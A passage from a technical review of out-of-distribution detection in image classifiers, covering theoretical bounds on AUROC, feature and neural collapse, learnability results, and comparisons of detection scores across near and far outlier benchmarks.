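| 0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

Many pairs of distributions don't reach the ceiling. In the earlier example with two noisy signals, each kind of outlier shifted one signal by two standard deviations. This gives d = 0.68 and a ceiling of 0.95, but the best possible AUROC was 0.92.

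The bound also works in reverse, because a measured AUROC shows how large d must be at least:

d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

Kim and Yoon's AUROC of 87.73% for detecting CIFAR-100 outliers with a CIFAR-10 classifier therefore implies that d was at least about 0.50. A low AUROC doesn't imply a small d, because the features may contain a difference that the score doesn't capture.

Near and far outliers each have their own d, so the bound doesn't create a trade-off between them. If near outliers overlap heavily with ID images, the ceiling for near outliers is low, but this doesn't affect the ceiling for far ones.

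### The network can only reduce the difference

Passing from image to feature to logits can't increase d. Suppose the network computes h = φ(x), and take any set B of features. The probability that h falls in B equals the probability that x falls in φ⁻¹(B), the set of images whose features are in B. Hence

|P_h(B) − Q_h(B)| = |P_x(φ⁻¹(B)) − Q_x(φ⁻¹(B))| ≤ d_x.

This holds for every B, so d_h ≤ d_x. The same argument applied to the final linear layer gives d_z ≤ d_h. Both inequalities are cases of the data-processing inequality for total variation distance.

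A single step can reduce d to 0. In the earlier three-class example, features A and C have the same logits. If every ID image had feature A and every outlier had feature C, d would be 1 for the features and 0 for the logits.

If the two groups of images contain different objects, they probably overlap very little as images, so d_x is close to 1. The important losses then happen inside the network. A detector can avoid them by reading an earlier layer or by passing the image through a second network, because d_h limits only detectors that use h alone.

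### When outliers receive ID features

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps outliers onto the features of ID images. It differs from neural collapse, which describes only training images, and either can occur without the other.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. In a two-dimensional plot, the network's features for pictures of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, because every furry, four-legged animal in the training data was a cat.

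Far outliers can collapse in the same way, as a linear model in *Beyond the Class Subspace* illustrates. Each input is x = ya + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, a is a fixed direction and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes the feature Ax and a classifier predicts y from it, with a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so training removes it. If an outlier differs from an ID input by a vector δ perpendicular to a, then

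A(x + δ) = Ax.

The feature is the same however large δ is. If every outlier is an ID input shifted in this way, d is zero for the features, and every score computed from them has an AUROC of 0.5.

Real networks aren't linear, and they usually do respond to obviously unfamiliar images. The example shows only that distance in the input doesn't guarantee distance in the features.

### Training on a single domain

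The problem may be worse for classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as satellite photographs or microscope slides. In CIFAR-10, differences in background and setting can help distinguish the classes, whereas in a collection of colon tissue slides, every class shares the features that identify an image as a slide, so those features don't help the classifier tell the classes apart.

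Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, claim that supervised training on a single domain inevitably discards this information. They divide an input into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which are independent of x_y. The theorem uses mutual information, written I(u; v), which measures how much knowing u reduces uncertainty about v and is zero when the two are independent. It assumes that the network's feature z keeps all the information about the label y and minimises

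I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where β is a constant. The conclusion is I(x_d; z) = 0.

Every feature that keeps all the label information has the same I(z; y), so only the first term, I(x; z), matters. Since the network computes z from x without randomness, I(x; z) equals the entropy of z, the amount of information it contains. The minimum is therefore a feature that contains the label and nothing else. The label depends only on x_y, so this feature is independent of x_d.

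But ordinary training minimises cross-entropy with weight decay, and the theorem is about a different objective. More seriously, the theorem doesn't determine what happens to images from outside the training domain. The mutual information is an average over the training distribution, so I(x_d; z) = 0 means only that z ignores domain features among images from the training domain. A network could output the class label for every colon slide and a completely different feature for everything else. It would satisfy the theorem and still detect every image from another domain.

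Because real networks may not discard all domain information, Yang and colleagues also use Fano's inequality, which relates mutual information to the lowest possible error. For instance, if half the images come from the training domain and a feature contains only 0.1 bits about which half an image belongs to, any detector using that feature must misclassify at least 32% of the images. This limit is valid, but it requires measuring the information over both groups of images, and the theorem covers only one of them.

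### What the single-domain experiments found

Yang and colleagues held out about a third of the classes in each of eleven single-domain datasets as near outliers, and repeated this with five random selections. The far outliers were images from other domains, including digits, street numbers, textures and chest X-rays. The next table gives AUROC followed by FPR@95, in per cent, averaged over ten of the datasets. FPR@95 here is presumably the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, since the experiments follow the later OpenOOD benchmark. DINOv2 is a vision model pretrained without labels on a broad collection of images, and "fine-tuned" means trained further on the single-domain classes.

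| Network | Score | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | KNN | 65.1 / 79.7 | 99.6 / 0.9 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | KNN | 75.8 / 61.9 | 91.0 / 25.4 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Energy | 78.0 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 41.4 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | KNN | 76.1 / 64.4 | 91.1 / 25.8 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 78.4 / 59.9 | 94.4 / 16.2 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the claim because they differ only in fine-tuning, which made the same score better at detecting near outliers and considerably worse at detecting far ones.

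The features still retained a lot of information about the domain. Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 94.4% on far outliers, which requires d to be at least about 0.67 on average. On the colon slides, energy and Mahalanobis distance used the same network, but energy had an FPR@95 of 70.7% on far outliers and Mahalanobis distance only 12.5%. Most of energy's failure there came from the logits or how it used them, not from the features.

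In the paper's detailed results, maximum softmax probability has an FPR@95 of 38.2% on MNIST digits for the colon classifier, which is poor for telling digits from tissue. The abstract gives 53% for medical images against MNIST, but that is the average over all eight far-outlier sets.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure I(x_d; z) directly, and that a feature could contain domain information that a score uses badly. Their experiments therefore show that fine-tuning hurts the detection of far outliers, but not that it removes all domain information from the features.

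They fix the problem with a domain filter, which computes a KNN distance in the features of the original DINOv2 and rejects any image farther away than 99% of the training images. The images that pass go to an ordinary detector on the fine-tuned network. With KNN as the second stage on the ResNet-50, FPR@95 on far outliers fell from 25.8% to 2.5%, and the figure for near outliers hardly changed. The filter worked badly on a collection of rock photographs, where FPR@95 on far outliers stayed at 52.5% because unusual training images, such as one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold too high.

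### Putting domain information back into the features

Yang and colleagues write that one representation can't maximise both domain and class information when training uses a single domain. Their theorem doesn't prove this for other ways of training. Concatenating the feature vectors of the original and fine-tuned networks would give a single vector that contains all the information in both.

*Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up from March 2026, tries to get both kinds of information into one ordinary network. It uses an unmodified DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's feature, subtracts the average, and removes the directions that separate the class averages. The remainder mostly describes style, texture and other variation within classes. The student network learns to classify the images and, through a small additional layer, to predict the direction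 of this remainder. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ(1 − cosine between predicted and actual remainder),

with λ = 1. After training, the teacher and the additional layer are no longer needed.

Averaged over eight datasets, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 rose from 91.2% to 95.6% on far outliers and from 72.4% to 77.6% on near ones. FPR@95 fell by about 11 percentage points on each. The gains were smaller when the student was itself a DINOv2, and near outliers remained difficult, since even the improved ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 59.1% on them. Still, the same score improved on both kinds of outlier, so more information about the domain didn't mean less information about the classes.

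The accompanying theorem supports a weaker claim than the paper's account of why detectors fail. It assumes that ID features lie almost entirely in the class subspace and that outliers look similar to ID images within that subspace. It bounds the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' KNN scores, which is the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. But a small Wasserstein distance doesn't imply a low AUROC. If every ID image scores −0.001 and every outlier −0.002, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001 and the AUROC is 1.

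The measurements also suggest that a useful signal often remains. In 38 of 40 ordinarily trained networks, outliers had more of their squared length outside the class subspace than ID images did. *Beyond the Class Subspace* acknowledges that other scoring rules might recover information that the usual ones miss.

### Learning a detector without seeing outliers

The limits so far apply to one fixed network. Learning theorists also study whether any algorithm can reliably produce a good detector from ID data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues answer this question for several collections of distributions in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

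Each case in such a collection consists of an ID distribution and an outlier distribution. The algorithm receives n ID examples and chooses a ranking function from a given set. Detection is learnable under AUROC if some algorithm satisfies

best AUROC available in the set − expected AUROC of the chosen function ≤ ε(n)

for every case in the collection, where ε(n) tends to zero as n grows. So one algorithm has to approach the best possible result against every outlier distribution in the collection without seeing any of them.

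The two-signal example fails this test because no score is best against both kinds of outlier, and the ID data don't indicate which kind will appear. Yet the maximum of the two signals did quite well on both, so a problem can be unlearnable in this sense even though one score detects both kinds.

Fang and colleagues express this conflict as a condition on mixtures. If detection is learnable, the best AUROC against a mixture of two outlier distributions must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each one. This condition can fail when the two outlier distributions overlap with the ID data in different places. Such cases occur in any collection that contains every possible pair of distributions, so detection isn't learnable over such a collection for any set of ranking functions that includes two that order some pair of inputs differently.

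They prove a similar result for the risk, the expected loss from wrong decisions, where overlap between outliers and ID images causes trouble even with one kind of outlier. The algorithm has no information about how common outliers will be. Suppose outliers and ID images have identical distributions. If outliers make up 10% of inputs, the best rule accepts everything and is wrong on 10% of them. If outliers make up 90%, the best rule rejects everything and is also wrong on 10%. Any single rule averages 50% errors across the two situations.

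Detection can be unlearnable even when there is no overlap. One theorem covers sets of ranking functions with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a set of functions can produce. If the input space is large enough compared with that dimension, and for any chosen point the set contains a function that ranks it below all others, some non-overlapping outlier distribution will defeat every algorithm.

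Fang and colleagues then give conditions that restore learnability. If the number of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap, and the same assumption about ranking any point last holds, detection is learnable under AUROC exactly when every case has a ranking function with an AUROC of 1. Digital images meet the first condition, since there are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32-by-32 colour images, but learning could require an impractically large number of examples.

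Another condition bears more directly on near and far outliers. Suppose the input space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible ID distributions. Detection is then learnable under risk if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule is almost optimal both on ID data and against every outlier distribution that might accompany it. Such a rule resembles the uniformly most powerful tests discussed earlier. The impossibility theorems aren't stated in terms of near and far outliers, but Fang and colleagues interpret their positive results as showing that detection is learnable when outliers differ clearly from ID images in both content and style.

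### How a gap between the groups helps

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gets more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learning requires the same number of examples to be enough for every ID distribution in the collection, while non-uniform learning lets that number vary by distribution.

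They call outliers far if every possible outlier is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, and treat detection without such a gap as the near case. The distances are measured in the input or feature space, so a benchmark's near outliers could be far in this sense.

The algorithm for far outliers accepts any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and as the training set grows, it accepts almost all ID inputs. This rule is a KNN score with k = 1 and one threshold. If a benchmark's near and far outliers are all more than τ from the ID data, this score can detect both to any desired accuracy, given enough training examples.

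Results for other assumptions are mixed:

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | not always possible | not always possible |
| Gap greater than τ | possible | possible if the ID region has limited size |
| No overlap, and ID or outlier density varies smoothly | possible | possible if the ID region has limited size |
| No overlap, convex ID region | not always possible in two or more dimensions | not always possible in two or more dimensions |
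| No overlap, convex ID region and an ID density | possible | not always possible |

Without further assumptions, infinitely many cases fit any finite set of ID examples, and they differ in which unseen inputs are outliers. An algorithm that is cautious about accepting inputs has to reject many ID ones. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) on every case where ID inputs and outliers don't overlap. This limit is 25% when half the inputs are outliers.

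A smooth density can't change too abruptly, so if the ID density is zero wherever outliers occur, it must also be low nearby. An algorithm can then estimate the density and accept only regions where it is high enough, rejecting few ID inputs. This works for near outliers and requires no minimum gap between them and the ID inputs.

All these results apply to the space in which the detector works. Two groups of images may have a clear gap between them in pixel space but no gap in a network's features, because of feature collapse. Working directly with pixels would avoid this, but it would take an impossibly large training set to cover all ordinary photographs with small balls around the training images.

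### Every score has undetectable alternatives

A 2021 result from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath requires even weaker assumptions. As Jaziri and colleagues restate it, if different inputs have the same score with positive probability, then some distribution Q differs from the ID distribution P but gives exactly the same distribution of scores. The score then does no better than chance at distinguishing Q from P.

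Constructing Q means changing how common different inputs are without changing how common each score is. Suppose half the ID images at every score are cats and half are dogs. A collection of only the cats then has the same distribution of scores as the full ID collection, so the score can't distinguish the two.

Those cats aren't outliers in the sense used for image classifiers, since their class appears in the training data. Jaziri and colleagues' proof always redistributes probability among inputs that are possible under P, so by itself it doesn't show that a score will miss images of new classes. It does show that no detector can beat chance against every distribution other than P, so guaranteeing that a detector works requires some assumption about the outliers.

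Every score has some distribution that it can't detect, but that distribution can differ between scores. So the result doesn't imply that any particular set of near or far outliers is undetectable, and it doesn't depend on the distinction between near and far.

Jaziri and colleagues extend the result to two different distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, that both produce the same scores as P. They use this to argue for detectors that measure several statistics. Measuring more statistics leaves fewer distributions undetectable, but the same construction still works unless every input produces a different list of values.

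### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues more directly criticize detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on ID classes. Scores such as maximum softmax probability measure whether the classifier is unsure which class to choose, and feature distances measure whether the network's representation of the input is unusual. Neither is the same as the input coming from another distribution.

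A classifier can be unsure about ID images and confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images from the "striped" category of Textures, which are OOD, received the same confidence as ID images, and the scores did no better than chance.

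Better estimates of uncertainty don't necessarily improve detection. Bayesian methods try to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, which should be greater for unfamiliar inputs. But this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and with unlimited ID data it would vanish even though outliers still exist. In a three-class test by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as they added training data.

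They also tried to measure how much error is unavoidable. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both ID and outlier features to separate the two. They treat the oracle's shortfall from an AUROC of 1 as irreducible, because ordinary detectors don't have access to outliers. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still more than 5% for their largest model, a version of DINOv2.

Calling the oracle's error "irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might do better. Suppose three classes are at the corners of an equilateral triangle and all the outliers are at its centre. No linear score can have an AUROC above 2/3, but the distance from the centre has an AUROC of 1. This particular weakness almost disappears with a thousand classes, where a linear score could reach 0.999. The true limit depends on d, and apart from sampling error, the oracle's error can only overestimate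 it.

Li and colleagues used examples of outliers to find the feature directions most useful for Mahalanobis distance, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But on one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, which they regard as a difficult near-outlier set, made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The useful directions were partly different for each set, and they couldn't be identified from ID data alone.

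A detector can work even if its score doesn't directly measure whether an image is out-of-distribution. It only has to rank most ID images above most outliers, and unfamiliar images often produce less confident predictions or unusual features. KNN managed this for both near and far outliers on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier. The failures that Li and colleagues describe are real and show that the scores aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that the scores are useless.

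Their example with cats and dogs is also unusually hard for the detector, because a network with three classes needs to learn very little about animals. A network trained on many similar classes has to learn finer distinctions, which may also separate new classes from old ones. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but found that the largest models still made errors.

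Their own alternative has a further difficulty. They argue that a detector should estimate the probability that an input is an outlier, which depends on the likelihood ratio p(x | outlier)/p(x), so a good model of the ID data isn't enough. In their one-dimensional example, outliers average two standard deviations above the ID mean. A badly wrong density model, with its mean far below the true one, detects them better than the correct model because it assigns higher density to smaller values.

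But this advantage depends on knowing which side of the ID mean the outliers will be on, just as with feature lengths, which can be unusually long or short. If the outliers were below the mean, the wrong model would do far worse than chance. Li and colleagues recommend estimating a ratio instead, but that also requires an assumption about the outliers.

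## Do measured detectors fail on one kind of outlier?

In Abrahao's own measurements on ordinarily trained ResNet-18s, at least one standard score does clearly better than chance on both near and far outliers. Each cell in the table gives AUROC followed by FPR@95, in per cent. FPR@95 is presumably the share of ID images flagged as outliers, as in the later OpenOOD convention.

| Training set | Score | Near outliers | Far outliers |
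|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 48.18 | 90.57 / 33.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 87.58 / 61.32 | 90.80 / 33.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | KNN | 90.64 / 34.00 | 91.02 / 28.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReAct | 87.11 / 63.56 | 90.42 / 44.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | ASH | 75.27 / 86.78 | 78.49 / 79.03 |
| ImageNet-200 | Maximum softmax probability | 83.34 / 54.82 | 90.13 / 35.42 |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 82.50 / 60.21 | 90.86 / 34.85 |
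| ImageNet-200 | KNN | 80.40 / 64.84 | 93.05 / 28.07 |

Every score performs well above chance on both kinds of outlier. The weakest, ASH, is poor on both. It removes some of a feature's entries and rescales the rest before computing the logits.

On CIFAR-10, KNN has the highest AUROC of the five scores on both near and far outliers, and its two results differ by less than half a point. On ImageNet-200, the three scores rank in opposite orders on near and far outliers, with KNN last on near ones and first on far ones. Choosing a score for ImageNet-200 therefore involves a trade-off, but between good and somewhat better results. KNN's AUROC on near outliers is only 2.9 points below that of maximum softmax probability.

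Neural collapse is an unlikely cause of the reversal. Abrahao writes that collapse is weaker on ImageNet-200, where the number of classes is closer to the 512 feature dimensions. The trade-off therefore appears in the less collapsed of the two classifiers. The two benchmarks also define near and far differently, because the ImageNet-200 groups depend on how well earlier detectors performed.

On CIFAR-100, far outliers were harder to detect than near ones. After 200 epochs, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 81.15% on near outliers and 76.49% on far ones, and KNN had 80.88% and 77.45%.

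Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for KNN and ViM, given earlier, are similar. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on part of CIFAR-100, on SVHN and on random-noise images. A version of KNN that uses only angles had AUROCs of 84.87%, 85.03% and 99.11%, respectively.

Mahalanobis distance came closer to failing in Ray's experiment, with an AUROC of 57.46% on CIFAR-100 images and 85.58% on noise. But it reached only 60.66% on SVHN, a far set, so it didn't fail only on near outliers. Ray's network classified only 87% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 95% for Abrahao's, and had probably not collapsed much.

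The results look worse if one threshold has to catch 95% of every outlier set, because it must be strict enough for the hardest one. For KNN on CIFAR-10, it would flag at least 36% of ID images, the rate needed for Textures alone. On ImageNet-200, it would flag at least 65%, compared with about 28% for far outliers alone. Both rates would be too high for many uses.

### Twenty scores on classifiers with measured collapse

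Proposition 5 covers none of the scores in the table above, but it does cover class typical matching (CTM), the largest cosine between a feature and any class weight. The May 2026 version of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark includes CTM.

They compared twenty scores on 280 VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch and 40 vision transformers fine-tuned after pretraining on ImageNet. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet.

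Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also measured how collapsed the networks were. Their measure of self-duality is

2 − 2 cos(W, M),

where M contains the centred class means and the cosine treats each matrix as one long vector. It is 0 when the class weights and class means match up to a common scale. On the VGG-13s it ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 across the four training sets, which corresponds to cosines of 0.94 to 0.98. On the transformers it ranged from 0.85 to 1.27, or cosines of only 0.37 to 0.57. The spread within classes was also smaller on the VGG-13s. They were therefore much closer to neural collapse, although their class means weren't perfectly evenly spaced.

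They ranked all twenty scores on each outlier set and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. This gives one or more "top cliques", groups of scores whose average ranks don't differ significantly from the winner's or from one another's. These groups are more informative than a single winner because the top few scores often differ by less than the variation between training runs.

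The outlier groups are the near, mid and far ones that they derived from CLIP.

| Outliers | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | no consistent leader |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

NNGuide multiplies the negated energy by a measure of how similar the feature is to those of training images with high scores. fDBD averages the feature's distances to the decision boundaries of the other classes and divides by its distance from the mean training feature. The residual is the part of the feature outside the main directions in which ID features vary, and kernel PCA reconstruction error is a nonlinear version of it. ViM combines the residual with energy. pNML estimates how much the prediction could change after refitting the last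 layer with the test image included under each possible label.

On the VGG-13s, the results resemble a weak form of Abrahao's claim. Energy and maximum logit, which depend partly on feature length, perform best on near outliers, while CTM, which ignores length, does better on farther ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest this is because some far outliers have unusually long features, which raise the logits but don't affect CTM.

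This explanation differs from Proposition 5, in which far outliers have features as long as those of ID images. If far outliers had unusually long features, a feature-norm score could detect them by flagging unusual lengths. The explanation is also an inference from the rankings rather than from measured feature lengths.

On the transformers, by contrast, scores that measure how much of a feature lies outside the usual ID directions do well on all three groups, although the top scores change. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that pretraining on ImageNet leaves the network with directions for many kinds of object that the new classes don't need. An outlier can then produce a strong response in directions that the final classifier ignores.

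Even on the VGG-13s, the best scores don't always change with the kind of outlier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated the analysis with OpenOOD's near and far groups. For the CIFAR-10 network, which showed clear signs of collapse, energy, maximum logit and NNGuide were statistically tied for best on both groups.

### How far one angular score falls short

Rankings don't show whether a lower-ranked score does badly or is only slightly worse than the best one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report some differences in AUGRC (the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve), and these can be converted into AUROC.

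AUGRC is the average generalised risk as the share of test images accepted rises from 0 to 1, with the most familiar images accepted first. The generalised risk at any point is the number of outliers accepted so far divided by the total number of test images, so a lower AUGRC is better.

It equals the probability that, if one draws two test images at random, the second is an outlier and scores at least as high as the first. Let π be the share of outliers in the test. The second image is an outlier with probability π. If the first is an ID image, the outlier scores higher with probability 1 − AUROC, and if the first is another outlier, it does so half the time. Hence

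AUGRC = π [(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π/2].

On a given test set, the choice of score affects AUGRC only through AUROC, so the two measures rank scores identically. When half the test images are outliers, a change of 0.001 in AUGRC corresponds to a change of 0.4 percentage points in AUROC.

The reported AUGRC differences appear to be in thousandths. They can't be percentage points, because one change to a score improved AUGRC by 38.6 on average, and going from a completely inverted ranking to a perfect one improves it by at most 25 percentage points.

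Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested using the same score on all of 56 further networks, this time ResNet-18s. CTM was the best fixed choice. Its AUGRC was worse than that of the best score for each case by the following average amounts.

| Outliers | Shortfall in AUGRC (thousandths) | Equivalent in AUROC, with half the images outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.07 | 0.8 points |
| Mid | 3.52 | 1.4 points |
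| Far | 2.40 | 1.0 points |

The shortfall in AUROC would be somewhat larger for test sets with unequal numbers of ID images and outliers.

These figures are strong evidence against the first half of Abrahao's claim as a description of ordinary networks. On near outliers, a score that uses only the cosines with the class weights came within about a point of the best of twenty scores. It could be close to chance only if all twenty were, which is very unlikely because standard scores reached about 80 to 90% on near outliers in Abrahao's ResNet-18s.

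Relative to the best available score, CTM also did almost as well on far outliers as on near ones. CTM was therefore a good single score for both, even though other scores ranked above it in many individual cases.

The benchmark does not test the second half of the claim as directly, because none of its twenty scores depends on feature length alone. Park and colleagues' results for the plain feature norm, described earlier, remain the closest test.

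### Choosing a score from the classifier's geometry

A user who can't rely on one score might choose a different one for each classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a selector that makes this choice using eight measurements of neural collapse. They cover the spread within classes, the match between weights and class means, and how equal the lengths and angles are among the weights and among the means.

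The selector fits a separate logistic regression for each score to predict whether that score will be in the top clique. Each regression's inputs are the eight measurements, the training set, and whether the outliers are near, mid or far. For a new classifier, the selector recommends every score with a predicted probability above one half.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained the selector on VGG-13s and tested it on the 56 ResNet-18s. They measured its regret, the difference in AUGRC between the best recommended score and the best score overall. Average regret was 1.02 on near outliers, 1.18 on mid ones and 0.39 on far ones. These values are 51%, 67% and 84% lower than the regret from always using CTM.

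The selector's reductions amount to a gain of only about 0.4 to 0.9 points of AUROC if half the test images were outliers, because CTM was already close to the best score.

The comparison also favours the selector, because it recommended 4.2 to 6.5 scores per case on average and the regret counts only the best of them. A user without outlier examples wouldn't know which recommended score to use, whereas CTM is a single score. Measuring the selector's practical value would require picking one score from each list without looking at the outliers, or comparing each list with randomly chosen lists of the same length.

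More importantly, the user has to tell the selector which kind of outlier to expect. CLIP can assign a new collection of outliers to a group, but only if the user already has examples from it. The selector therefore can't resolve the conflict when either kind might appear.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found evidence that collapse affects which scores work well. Classifiers with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.68 across the four training setups. The selector also lost little accuracy when they removed the training set's name from its inputs, so most of its useful information came from the geometry and the kind of outlier.

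The selector favours CTM when the classes are tight and closely match the weights. This fits the earlier example, where tighter classes made an outlier at a fixed angle easier to detect, but conflicts with part (a) of Proposition 5. The selector applies the same collapse coefficients to near, mid and far outliers, so it doesn't show whether the benefit is smaller for near ones.

### Does detection get worse as features collapse?

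Researchers have tried to strengthen collapse in different ways, with conflicting results for detection.

The simplest way is to train longer. The table gives near-outlier AUROCs, averaged over three seeds, for the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers that Abrahao trained for 100 to 400 epochs.

| Epochs | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.25 | 80.81 | 80.30 |
| 200 | 81.15 | 81.66 | 80.88 |
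| 300 | 81.41 | 81.92 | 81.00 |
| 400 | 81.69 | 82.03 | 81.31 |

All three scores improved at every step, mostly between 100 and 200 epochs. Abrahao attributes the improvement to the classifier converging towards neural collapse. However, the results don't isolate the effect of collapse, because longer training also gives the network more time to learn useful features, and Abrahao doesn't report how collapsed the networks were at each stage.

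The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier trained for 100 epochs has an AUROC of 77.75% with KNN instead of 80.30%, a 2.55-point difference that is larger than the whole gain from another 300 epochs. With energy, its AUROC is 79.38% instead of 80.81%. The steady rise within the table is probably real, since results varied between seeds by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points, but comparisons between tables aren't reliable.

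This matters for far outliers because their results are scattered across the paper. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 78.55% on them after 100 epochs and 76.49% after 200. If the networks were comparable, longer training made far outliers harder to detect and near outliers easier, which would be a trade-off, though not the one in Proposition 5. But the two-point drop is no larger than the unexplained differences between Abrahao's baselines.

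Ray instead strengthened the first property of collapse directly with CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each feature and the centre of its class during training. Ray expected this to improve detection but found that it made detection worse.

The detector in this experiment takes features from an early and a late layer of a ResNet-18. It computes the Mahalanobis distance after scaling each feature vector to unit length, the largest cosine similarity to a class mean, and the uncertainty of the prediction. A small neural network combines these into one score. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

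| Training | Part of CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 89.55 | 91.63 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Without CenterLoss | 90.79 | 93.72 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

Detection was worse with CenterLoss on all three sets, but the comparison uses only one training run of each version. Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds and got an average AUROC of 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the other version varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, roughly the same as the observed gap of 1.17. Two runs of the same method would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that CenterLoss does harm, though it is a reason to test the effect properly.

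Even if the harm is real, it would be compatible with Abrahao's results, because longer training lets all the properties of collapse develop together, whereas CenterLoss directly rewards only tighter classes. Ray also trained for at most 40 epochs and used a different detector. As Ray notes, Haas and colleagues reported in 2022 that scaling features to unit length during training made collapse happen earlier and improved detection, so how collapse comes about may matter.

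Ray suggests that CenterLoss may distort the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis distance uses. Hui and colleagues found that training features can collapse while the features of new ID images stay spread out, which could cause such a distortion.

Suppose features vary along two directions, and new ID images have a variance of 1 along each. Outliers have the same variances but are shifted by 3 along the second direction. If the training images also have a variance of 1 in both directions, Mahalanobis distance gives the two directions equal weight, and its AUROC is 0.95. Now suppose CenterLoss reduces the variance of the training images along the first direction to 0.01 but doesn't change the new images. Mahalanobis distance divides squared deviations by the training variance, so it gives the first direction a hundred times as much weight as the second. Outliers and new ID images don't differ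 along the first direction, so the AUROC falls to about 0.56.

The detector fails in this example because its covariance is estimated from training images, which are more tightly clustered than new ID images. Neither the new ID images nor the outliers have moved. Maximum softmax probability doesn't use the training covariance, so it wouldn't fail in this way. Estimating the covariance from ID images that the network hadn't trained on would also avoid the problem.

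The effect of collapse therefore probably depends on the score and on whether new ID images collapse along with the training images. A better experiment would vary only the strength of collapse, measure it on both training and new ID images, and test several scores on near and far outliers separately. None of these experiments does all of that, but so far they provide no evidence that any standard score approaches chance on near outliers as an ordinary classifier collapses.

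### When the labels near and far are wrong

A detector can also appear to fail on one kind of outlier because of how researchers built the test. The near and far labels, for instance, can differ between tests. OpenOOD counts SVHN's house numbers as far from CIFAR-10, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's procedure places them in the mid group.

Their procedure combines four measures of distance, which disagree about SVHN. One compares the mean and covariance of CLIP's features for CIFAR-10 with those for each outlier set, and it ranks SVHN as the farthest of the eight sets. Another compares each image with text descriptions of the CIFAR-10 classes, and it ranks SVHN as the closest. The text measure also varied the most between versions of CLIP. The other three gave similar orders with each version, so the groups don't depend heavily on which version is used.

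How outlier datasets are grouped can change which scores appear best. For transformers trained on CIFAR-100, OpenOOD's far group produces a top clique of eight scores. With three groups, kernel PCA reconstruction error leads alone on mid outliers, and the residual and ViM lead on far ones. Grouping datasets with different winners makes the scores harder to tell apart, so a score that suits only some far outliers may look equally good on all of them.

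### Outlier sets that contain familiar images

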